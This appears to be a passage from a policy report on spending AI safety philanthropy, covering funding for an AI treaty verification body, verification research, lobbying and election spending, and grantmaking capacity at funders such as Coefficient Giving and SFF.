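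Members can also fail to make compulsory payments, as the IAEA found in 2026. In May, members owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had charged for 2025, according to an EU (2026) statement. By June, the overdue total had reached €250 million. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that without more money it couldn't pay staff or fund key operations after mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, hadn't paid their current dues, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*.

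The crisis was still going on in September. In the Korea Times column, two former Australian officials blame late payment by the United States and China, which are responsible for 45% of the budget. Members lose their vote only once they are more than two years behind, so a government can cause serious trouble by paying late without losing its vote. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported a similar warning in 2023, when members owed over €200 million.

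Other bodies have the same problem. Deutsch reported that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget, largely because of unpaid US dues, and planned to pause operations in December. Stricker (2026) noted in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had itself described two leading non-proliferation agencies as advancing American security.

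An AI treaty would be especially exposed to late payment, because the two countries with the most to inspect would probably also owe the most money. If their combined share were 45% of the example budget, they would owe $164 million a year, and either could slow inspections by paying late.

Curl suggests basing dues on something related to the organisation's work, as the International Maritime Organization does by charging according to the size of each country's merchant fleet. For AI, the obvious measure is the number of chips. But countries could then pay less by under-declaring their chips, which inspectors would be trying to prevent. A sensible formula also doesn't guarantee payment. Curl praises the World Trade Organization for linking dues to trade, but the WTO planned to cut spending by about 10% in 2026 after the United States fell behind on its dues (Le Poidevin, 2026, *WTO plans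 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*).

Voluntary gifts give donors more control, and the Korea Times column warns that they can distort an agency's priorities. Curl reports that over 75% of the World Health Organization's budget was voluntary, and that some observers thought relying on these gifts made it slow to declare Covid-19 an emergency because it feared upsetting China. Private gifts to an AI inspectorate would carry a similar risk if the donors owned shares in the companies it inspected. Curl cites proposals to require several donors for each project and to cap each donor's share.

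Governments would find it harder to withhold fees paid by companies. Curl estimates that charging about 45 AI companies $200,000 each for audits would raise around $10 million a year, less than 3% of the example budget. Covering the whole budget would require about $8.1 million from each company. That is far more than the $2.2 million an average listed American company spends complying with one financial reporting law, but little for a company like Anthropic. Alternatively, if the treaty covered 10 million chips, a fee of $36 per chip would be enough, the price of renting one for 12 hours. National laws would still have to require the fees, and an inspectorate dependent on that money might be reluctant to recommend shutting a large data centre.

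The safest arrangement would probably combine fees with assessed dues and a cash reserve. A reserve covering six months of the example budget would be about $180 million, which members could pay when they joined. The organisation should also avoid copying a UN rule that makes the Secretariat credit unspent money back to members, even when it underspent only because members paid late. In 2026 the United Nations described the result as a vicious cycle of shrinking cash.

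### Research needed before countries could rely on verification

How soon verification could work depends on what the treaty forbids. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors using simple methods in labs and data centres could already make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, judging that countries can't yet verify detailed rules on data centre computations but could after five years of serious effort.

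These views mostly fit together. It is fairly easy to check that a known data centre is switched off, because its power use drops, but much harder to check that a running one is serving customers and not training a forbidden model. IFP warns that without better technology, an agreement to slow down only the most dangerous work could turn into a general pause. Better verification would therefore let governments adopt a narrower ban, which should be easier to accept.

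Very few people are working on this. IFP's August 2026 recommendations put the number at barely 50 worldwide, even by optimistic measures, and say most of the promising ideas haven't become working prototypes. IFP recommends that CAISI, the US government's model-testing center, lead a consortium with industry to coordinate the research. The consortium would:

- give researchers test equipment, since one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal prototyping cluster tens of millions
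- run prizes, paid for by philanthropists, for well-defined problems such as working out what a data centre is doing from its power use
- build a complete data centre that outsiders can verify, and have intelligence agencies look for ways to cheat

IFP also wants DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation to run their own programmes. It would have intelligence agencies track where foreign competitors keep their chips, because no device can check a data centre that nobody has found. IFP's earlier proposal, *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, made a commercial case for some of the same technology, which could also protect customers' data and make chip exports safer.

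IFP's larger competition may be the most useful idea. Each team gets a small cluster and makes mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team cheated. Verification devices would face determined attackers in real use, so a device that only its inventors have tested is worth little.

IFP gives equipment prices but no total for the programme. A rough budget for five years, the period Harack and colleagues use, might look like this. The cost per person is the earlier estimate for a safety researcher, and the other figures are assumptions.

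| Item | Calculation | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 50 people, then 100, 200, 400 and 400, at $450,000 a year | $518M |
| Test clusters | 5 at $30M | $150M |
| Pilot data centre | – | $100M |
| Prizes | – | $50M |
| Total | | $818M |

That averages $164 million a year, about 9% of the highest estimate of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026. Hiring would be harder than finding the money. If the number of people grew by only 21% a year, the rate for technical safety research as a whole, there would be about 107 in the fifth year instead of 400. Recruiting from chip design and cybersecurity, which are both much larger fields than AI safety, would help.

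China may not trust devices developed by a consortium run by the US government. IFP partly addresses this by recommending that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Chinese engineers would need to take part early, or at least receive the designs and be free to try to break them. Otherwise the United States could spend five years building equipment that China refuses to install.

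### Whether political will is the real limit

Many people doubt that money spent on verification would make a treaty more likely. Curl thinks politics is probably a bigger barrier than funding, because the United States and a few allies control most of the AI hardware supply chain and can already set their own rules and export controls. They have little reason to give that power to an international body.

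The history of arms control supports this view. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification rules in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but politics better explained the exceptions. START I, between two rivals that wanted to check each other, scored 59. The treaty on biological weapons, which could kill enormous numbers of people, scored 19 because countries never agreed on how to verify it. The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, but the gap between these two treaties is large. Agreements with many members also tended to have weaker verification than those between two countries.

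Better verification can still change what governments are willing to accept. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of checking missiles late in the Cold War gave negotiators more options and helped produce the 1987 missile treaty. But better verification only persuades leaders who fear cheating more than they want to win the race.

The nuclear test ban treaty's organisation built a worldwide monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Good verification removed one argument against the treaty, but it still isn't in force because some of the countries that must ratify it haven't done so.

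It therefore makes sense to pay for verification research before governments agree to a treaty, but not for 400 inspectors, who would have no sites to inspect yet. Friendly countries could start with a trial. If the American and British testing institutes each inspected a data centre in the other's country five times, the ten visits would cost about $1.5 million at the rates above. Their inspectors would learn how long it takes to count 100,000 chips and which rooms the owners don't want them to enter.

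## Lobbying and public campaigns

Some people think much of a large AI safety budget should go to politics, because better verification can't make a government want an AI treaty, and national laws on AI need votes too.

### The argument for spending billions on politics

*How to actually spend billions on AI safety* (2026), a post from the blog The Counterfactual that the Effective Altruism Forum republished, argues for funding public campaigns. According to the post, the research field has only a few thousand people, too few to absorb billions, and frontier labs can ignore any safety method that the law doesn't require. It argues that film studios, advertising agencies and election campaigns already know how to reach hundreds of millions of people and could take large sums immediately.

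The post proposes three uses for the money:

- Media and movement building would include streaming films, national advertising, polling, and coalitions of parents, workers, environmentalists and others with their own complaints about AI.
- Political infrastructure would include lobbying groups, election spending to counter the industry's, and support for sympathetic politicians in both parties.
- The rest would go to hiring grantmakers and senior researchers, offering prizes for technical problems, and building an endowment.

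The claim about research is mostly right for spending on people, since $1 billion a year would pay for more technical researchers than exist. It is weaker for spending on compute, because AI agents could use $1 billion of compute a year if their work turned out to be easy to check.

Labs already use safety methods that make their products more reliable, but they have much less reason to adopt precautions that delay a release or help a competitor. A law could change that. However, it can't require a method nobody has invented, so lobbying and public campaigns depend partly on safety research.

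Media companies can absorb large sums, but that doesn't show what the spending would achieve. The post's example is *The AI Doc*, a documentary that sold about 64,000 tickets in US cinemas and made $713,480, despite an Oscar-winning director and good reviews. *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached 100 million households because Netflix promoted it to subscribers.

The post is more convincing on public opinion, where support for AI safety is widespread but weak. It cites figures showing that 73% of Americans favour safety mandates, but only 24% of voters in a spring 2026 Yale poll rated AI as important, compared with 84% for the cost of living. Getting people who already agree to vote on the issue or call Congress is a more realistic aim than persuading those who disagree.

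### What US charities may fund

Most AI safety nonprofits are public charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct gifts to them. These charities may do some lobbying but may never support or oppose a candidate. Under the clearer of two tests, a charity can spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its annual budget on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to a cap of $1 million a year, which it reaches with a budget of $17 million. At most a quarter of the allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill.

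| Activity | Public charity | Private foundation | 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research, journalism, public education | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not its purpose |
| Lobbying for a law or ballot measure | Up to the limit | Effectively no | Unlimited | Not its purpose |
| Supporting or opposing candidates | No | No | Yes, if not its main activity | Unlimited |

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Donors can't deduct gifts to super PACs or 501(c)(4) groups. Foreign citizens who aren't permanent residents can't give to US election campaigns.

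The definition of lobbying is narrow, so charities can do a lot to influence policy without lobbying. They can publish an analysis that reaches a firm conclusion about a bill, as long as it is balanced. They can also make a film about AI risk that doesn't tell viewers to call Congress about a particular law, or try to influence regulations written by government agencies. A foundation can't pay a charity specifically to lobby, but it can give general support to one that lobbies.

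Spending $100 million a year on lobbying would take a hundred charities, each spending up to the $1 million cap, so most of the money would have to go through 501(c)(4) groups. That limits how much of the coming AI fortunes can pay for politics. Money already in a donor-advised fund cannot go to a super PAC, and neither can the Public Benefit Fund's Anthropic shares.

### What each side spends on lobbying

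The Counterfactual puts the AI industry's federal lobbying at $105 million in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Both totals are hard to interpret because a lobbyist paid to work on AI may also be working on taxes or trade for the same client.

Meta spent nearly $6 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. The government watchdog POGO, which counts more spending than Issue One does, found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more in the third quarter than a year earlier.

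Some of this money supports regulation. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on issues including AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Independent safety groups have much less money. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, spent $310,000 in all of 2025.

### What each side spent on the midterms

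Groups that favour stricter AI regulation outspent their opponents in federal elections. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) used a tracker of federal filings to put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules and about $27.9 million from the side that wants light regulation. Another tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), counted $79 million across 68 seats. These totals leave out state races, where Meta was spending $65 million to elect officials friendly to AI, according to The Counterfactual.

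| Network | Money and aims | General election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $25M each from investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25M from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna; wants one light federal law to override state laws | Lost all three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Gifts from Anthropic's chief executive and researchers; wants binding rules for frontier labs | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
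| Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers and teachers' unions; wants to make AI industry money a liability | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors; opposes candidates it sees as too close to the industry | All six targets lost |

Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred its gifts from being spent on elections.

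The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million attacking Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and groups favouring regulation spent more than $18 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Rogelberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Leading the Future beat Bores but didn't stop the election of someone who wants to regulate AI.

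### How much the midterm results prove

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November, which Gage warns makes the effect of the money hard to isolate. Public First, for example, supported candidates from both parties. All four Democrats whom Gage names won, while four of the five Republicans lost. The simplest explanation is that party mattered far more than Public First's help.

The other two groups' perfect records are also less impressive than they look. Their eleven targets were only ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, whose defeats the national swing may help explain. The swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but nobody has shown that AI spending decided that race either.

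Win rates from earlier in the year are no better as evidence. By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, but many were already favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how backing favourites inflates a win rate. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

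AI became a bigger issue for voters. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people named other factors, including corruption and the cost of living. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity prices. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but few of those votes help a legislator decide what to do about testing frontier models.

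Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't decide most votes, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. If so, the year's largest improvement in the prospects for regulation came mainly from a change in party control that AI-related spending did little to cause.

### Evidence from political science

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, and researchers compared them with voters who weren't contacted. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Campaigns did better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow party labels.

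Advertising experiments have had similar results. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck showed 49 real adverts to randomly chosen groups among 34,000 people during the 2016 campaign. On average, an advert changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

Levitt (1994) compared House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, which controls for most differences in candidate quality. An extra $100,000 of campaign spending, about $250,000 today, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. By this rough estimate, one point costs at least $750,000 today, so the money matters only in very close races.

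Donations might still influence politicians directly. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. Three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect, or the opposite of the expected effect. But donations do seem to help donors get meetings. Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available.

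The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found almost no relationship between a side's resources and its success. On most issues, policy hadn't changed after four years, which favours supporters of the existing law. Kang (2016) modelled lobbying on federal energy legislation and found that spending had a very small effect on whether a provision passed. The spending still earned companies an average return of over 130%, because the provisions were worth so much to them. Lobbying for an AI law could likewise be worth the money, even if it only slightly raised the law's chances, provided the law would prevent enough harm.

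Lobbying experiments in state legislatures have had mixed results. In New Hampshire, Bergan (2009) found that emails from a group's supporters raised legislators' support for a smoke-free workplace bill by about 20 percentage points. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) ran four lobbying experiments in two legislatures and found no effect. Frontier AI bills face much better-funded opponents than most state bills, so lobbying for them would probably have a smaller effect than Bergan found.

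The evidence that journalism affects public attention is stronger. King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to publish articles on chosen policy subjects in randomly selected weeks. Over the week, the articles increased Twitter discussion of each subject by about 63% of a normal day's volume. This shows news coverage can put a subject on the public agenda, but the experiment didn't measure whether any law changed.

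### Counter-spending, partisanship and bought influence

Heavy spending can provoke the other side to spend more. The attack on Bores drew more than two dollars of support for him for every dollar Leading the Future spent. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he started giving because of Leading the Future's activity. Spending by AI safety supporters could also provoke their opponents, and perhaps already has. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

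Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, argues that the spending for Bores was worthwhile even though Bores lost, because it showed politicians that they would have support if the industry attacked them. There is some evidence for this. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico (*Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*) that the group was unlikely to repeat such an attack, and it later kept mostly to races for safe seats. But AI companies and their investors could outspend any philanthropist if they thought a law threatened their business, so safety donors have little to gain from starting an advertising war.

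Partisanship is a more serious risk. The morning after the election, Hashim projected that Democrats would hold at most 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes that most bills need and the two-thirds that a treaty needs. President Trump can also veto a bill. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races had run adverts against technology companies or data centres. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, their votes will be harder to get.

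Public First tries to avoid this by funding both parties, and donors told Curi that partisanship wasn't their main motive. Guardrails Alliance wants Democrats to take up the issue boldly, since Republican leaders oppose what most Americans want on AI. That may win elections, but it is a poor plan for passing a law before 2029. Donors could spend more on supporting the few Republican legislators who already favor AI safety rules, preferably by helping them with policy between elections, when the spending is less likely to look like an attack on the Republican Party.

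The last worry is that the public will see safety policy as something rich people bought. In the New York victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps not to expect any influence. The Counterfactual replies that its plan isn't astroturfing (faking grassroots support) because the grievances are real and the donors would be named. This reply is fair but incomplete. The law doesn't require 501(c)(4) groups to name their donors publicly, so disclosure would be voluntary. Naming donors also doesn't remove the financial interest of those who own shares in an AI company.

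### How much political work could absorb

The example below is a one-year budget for a large national programme. Its figure for election spending is half of the $44.4 million that the groups favouring stricter rules spent over the two-year cycle. The other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy researchers and bill drafters | 60 at $300,000 | $18.0M |
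| Federal lobbyists | 40 at $400,000 | $16.0M |
| State lobbying | 15 states at $500,000 | $7.5M |
| Grassroots organisers | 200 at $120,000 | $24.0M |
| Independent journalism | 50 reporters at $200,000 | $10.0M |
| Polling and message tests | – | $3.0M |
| Advertising | – | $30.0M |
| Elections | $44.4M over two years | $22.2M |
| Total | | $130.7M |

This is about 7% of the highest estimate of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026. Its federal lobbying alone would cost about 50 times what the CAIS Action Fund spent in 2025.

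Spending billions would be much harder to justify. Matching every dollar that Washington lobbyists received for AI work in 2025 would take about $130 million. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on the 2026 congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, so $2 billion from AI safety donors would have been more than half of what those groups spent. Only mass advertising could easily absorb that much money. At $10 million for 30 seconds, $1 billion would buy 100 Super Bowl slots, but the experiments on persuasion give little reason to expect the ads to have much effect.

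Adverts urging people who already support regulation to call Congress might work better. A funder could test this for about $10 million, the price of one Super Bowl slot, by choosing 40 local television markets and running the adverts in 20 of them, picked at random. The adverts would cost about $400,000 per market, and surveys and counting calls would cost another $2 million.

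## Grantmakers and the institutions that distribute the money

Donors who want to pay for a research institute, a treaty team or an advertising test usually rely on grantmakers, the people who find, investigate and recommend projects. By a rough count in March 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide did this full time for AI safety. If there are too few grantmakers, good projects can be left waiting for money that foundations already have.

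### From an idea to a payment

Many grants start when a funder publishes a request for proposals, which describes the work it wants to pay for, and people apply. Grantmakers also look for projects themselves. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Coefficient Giving funds, gives an example in its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. While working at Coefficient Giving, Julian Hazell noticed that training programmes had a good record in AI safety, and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The group had already considered this, but Hazell's advice and the grant persuaded it to go ahead.

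The grantmaker then investigates whether the project would do much good if it went well, and whether the applicants could carry it out. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, so the grantmaker also talks to their former colleagues and to neutral experts. AI safety grantmakers mostly use their own judgement and compare the proposal with similar past grants. Rough calculations help with smaller questions, such as how many people would attend a conference. The grantmaker also has to find out whether other funders turned the project down, and whether they had a good reason.

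If the project looks good, the grantmaker writes a recommendation, which may include conditions. The funder might pay for only part of the work, or promise more money once the team reaches a milestone. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator.

The contract and legal checks come after approval. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made its awards conditional on finishing these checks before payment. An individual may need a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money and oversees its use. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns that sending grants to Russia or India is almost impossible.

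Once the money arrives, the grantmaker checks in with the grantee, perhaps every other week or once a year, and eventually decides whether to renew the grant. 80,000 Hours heard several stories in which a grantmaker thought they had warned a struggling grantee, but the grantee was shocked when the funding ended.

### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote that dozens of donors hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, but very few people could find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If the job stayed empty, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

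Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), found this confusing. He quickly named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF hires people temporarily, and after a month or two they direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander reasoned that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

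Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can be short of money for several reasons:

- It wants a wider mix of funders, and money from anyone other than Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's threshold.
- Coefficient Giving funded it recently and can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for a renewal decision because no grantmaker has time to investigate.

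Only the last two are shortages of staff. Hiring a hundred grantmakers wouldn't give an organisation a second large funder or make a project below the threshold more valuable. So Alexander has a point that funders could distribute some of the money without many new hires. But $10 million for each of the five groups comes to $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

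Muehlhauser also said the new staff would spend most of their time on slower work. They would decide what the field lacks, design an organisation to provide it, find a founder and help them get started. He thinks the field needs dozens of such projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors. SFF's recommenders mainly respond to applications, which takes much less time per dollar.

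Some earlier evidence suggests that good projects are scarce as well. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical funding. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. The two shortages are connected, because creating a project takes far more of a grantmaker's time than approving one.

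Muehlhauser was recruiting, so he had a reason to stress the shortage of grantmakers, but other major funders told 80,000 Hours the same thing. In September, Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on its impact, yet Manifund noted that it had no open jobs by mid-October. Coefficient Giving had just finished a hiring round, and new staff need experienced managers, so for a while the shortage may be of people who can train grantmakers.

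### How much money one grantmaker can handle

Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 people working full time on AI safety grants. Of these, 43 are on its AI teams, and the rest represent part of its operations, communications and partnerships staff. If they distribute $1 billion a year, each handles about $13 million. At that rate, distributing $10 billion a year would take 750 people, many times the number who investigate AI safety grants today.

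If we count only the AI teams, each person distributes $23 million, so $10 billion would require 430 people plus their support staff. Either way, the number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the grants. A $20 million proposal takes longer to check than a $2 million one, but probably not ten times as long.

Coefficient Giving's two public lists for 2025 contain 232 grants, worth $1.8 million on average. That is about three grants for each of the 75 staff, but this is only a rough guide to the workload because the staff count is from the following year. The table shows how many people it would take to distribute $10 billion a year if each handled three grants.

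| Average grant | Number of grants | Staff needed | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2M | 5,000 | 1,667 | $6M |
| $5M | 2,000 | 667 | $15M |
| $10M | 1,000 | 333 | $30M |
| $20M | 500 | 167 | $60M |
| $50M | 200 | 67 | $150M |

Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million corresponds to an average grant of $10 million. Coefficient Giving's grants are growing toward that size. The average on its main public list of AI grants rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million for the 2026 grants published so far, and that list omits its biggest grants. Three of the year's large grants, to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, total almost $300 million, nearly a third of the expected total. Only two grantmakers recommended the Redwood grant.

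Larger grants can make up for a shortage of grantmakers, but not for a shortage of organisations to fund. If grants averaged $20 million, a funder could distribute $10 billion with about twice as many people as Coefficient Giving has now, but it would need 500 organisations able to spend $20 million each. At $450,000 per researcher, the money would pay for about 22,000 people for a year, many times the size of the field.

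### Project Tailwind and the shortage of founders

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to start AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of funding, which resemble investment rounds for start-up companies.

| Stage | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2M | 9 to 18 months | Develop the idea, build a team and test the approach |
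| Seed | $2M to $20M | 18 to 36 months | Launch the organisation and expand it |
| Scale | $20M to over $200M | – | Back an outstanding founding team, or expand an organisation with a strong record |

A team can get pre-seed money before it has set up a legal entity. If the idea is going well, the team could apply for seed funding after three months, without waiting for the pre-seed money to run out. At $450,000 per person, $2 million would pay for about four people for a year.

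Funding in stages limits how much a funder loses on ideas that fail. Suppose Coefficient Giving gave 100 teams $1 million each, then $10 million each to the 30 that did well enough, and later $100 million each to five of those. The total would be $900 million, of which only $100 million would go to untested teams. But this would require 100 founding teams and take several years, and the total would still be less than Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

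Few people can found an AI safety organization. A founder has to hire, raise money and manage staff, as in any new company, but can't use sales to judge whether the work is useful. Experts in AI safety disagree about basic assumptions, so a founder can't simply ask them what to build. The job requires both management experience and knowledge of which research matters. Many of the people who have both work at frontier labs, where leaving can mean giving up a lot of money.

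The field also has many fellowships and courses to train individual researchers but much less help for people starting organisations, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Project Tailwind tries to correct this with talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder, according to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*.

New organisations need managers soon after they are founded. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact grew from 6 people to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year. Its managers will have to recruit about 30 more people, give them useful work and notice when it goes badly. Coefficient Giving advises some applicants to start a team inside an existing organisation rather than found a new one. This is often sensible because the team can use the host's managers, accountants and reputation, but it also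 needs the host's leaders to agree with its plans.

### Other ways of giving out money

Foundations with permanent staff distribute most of the money, but AI safety donors use several other arrangements. Most of the figures in this table come from Manifund.

| Arrangement | Example | Size of grants | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Coefficient Giving | $12,000 to $160M | 12 days for one $10M grant; up to 3 months for some open calls |
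| Panel of recommenders | SFF's main 2026 round | $550,000 on average | About 5 months |
| Individuals with budgets | SFF's Speculators | From budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each | Outside the annual timetable |
| Rapid grants | BlueDot Impact | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| Themed call for proposals | Astralis Foundation | Mostly $100,000 to $2M | Within 8 weeks |

Astralis Foundation's funding call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about $10 million in total for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The foundation says the first application should take less than an hour. With a themed call, applicants don't have to guess what the funder wants, but the funder can miss good ideas outside the theme.

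#### SFF's panel

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of part-time recommenders how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to distribute between two projects. The recommender values the first $100,000 for project A at 10 points per dollar and anything beyond that at 2 points, and values the first $200,000 for project B at 5 points per dollar. An algorithm would give $100,000 to A and $200,000 to B. With several recommenders, the fund explains, the algorithm takes turns distributing money from each of them. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their values, and the donors make the final decision.

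This lets people with different views each fund what they think is best, while the donors keep control. The process worked less smoothly in 2026. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of that year's recommenders, says the fund told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. They were supposed to skim about 200 applications in one hour, or 18 seconds each, and form opinions on at least 50. Even spending all 30 hours on those 50 would have allowed 36 minutes per application.

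The valuations could also be wrong. One experienced recommender gave valuations implying that no applicant could use more than about $1.7 million well, and changed them after the critic objected. The critic also complained of faulty software and pointed out that no one tracks applicants from year to year. Still, the critic thought the fund's choices were probably worth more than half as much as those a better system would make with the same budget.

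SFF's organisers disputed some of this. They said that recommenders had divided up the detailed work, and that the number of proposals had risen from about 120 the year before. They also worried that a shorter application form would attract more careless applications. But Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that runs the fund, admitted in September that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applicants whom evaluators had recommended didn't get funding through it. One part of the round was supposed to distribute $2 million to $4 million but recommended $31 million. Applicants can't plan their hiring around a process this hard to predict.

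Lightcone Commons, whose developers worked on SFF's technology, is trying to improve on this system. If two donors like the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round, so a donor giving $10 million would pay twice as much as one giving $5 million. This makes it less tempting to wait for someone else to pay. The application has four required sections. The first round closed to applicants in late August, and recommendations were due two months later.

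Evaluators at Lightcone Commons earn 2% of the money that donors allocate to them. On a $45 million round, that comes to $900,000, or $60,000 each if 15 evaluators shared it equally. The pay may help recruit good evaluators, but it rewards them for attracting donors' money, not directly for spotting bad projects.

#### Individual grantors and small grants

SFF also gives about 40 people, called Speculators, their own budgets. They approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, while the recommenders were still working. Manifund has a similar system, in which individuals called regrantors make grants independently. These grants are quick because one person can approve them, and the budget limits how much that person can waste.

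The weakness of having many grantors is that an applicant rejected by one can ask another. Suppose each grantor has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular harmful project. If the applicant asks ten grantors who decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is about 40%. Grantors could reduce this risk by telling each other why they turned a project down.

BlueDot makes the smallest grants, averaging about $7,200. By 1 November it had awarded 1,276, worth $9.15 million in total. Distributing $1 billion this way would take around 140,000 grants, so small grants are better suited to finding people who could later use larger ones. They also help projects too small for the big foundations. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes applicants filling in slightly different forms for five funders, even though some need only $30,000 to survive another quarter. When grantmaking.ai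 gave away its first $1 million, 581 people and groups applied and 33 received money.

#### Prizes and government programmes

With a prize, a donor pays only for results and doesn't need to predict who will succeed. This works best when judges can easily recognise success, as with SFF's prize for starting inspections between frontier labs. It would work badly for a goal like understanding deception in AI models, since experts might disagree about whether anyone had achieved it. Entrants also have to pay for the work before they know whether they will win. SFF partly solves this by considering separate grants to support planned inspections.

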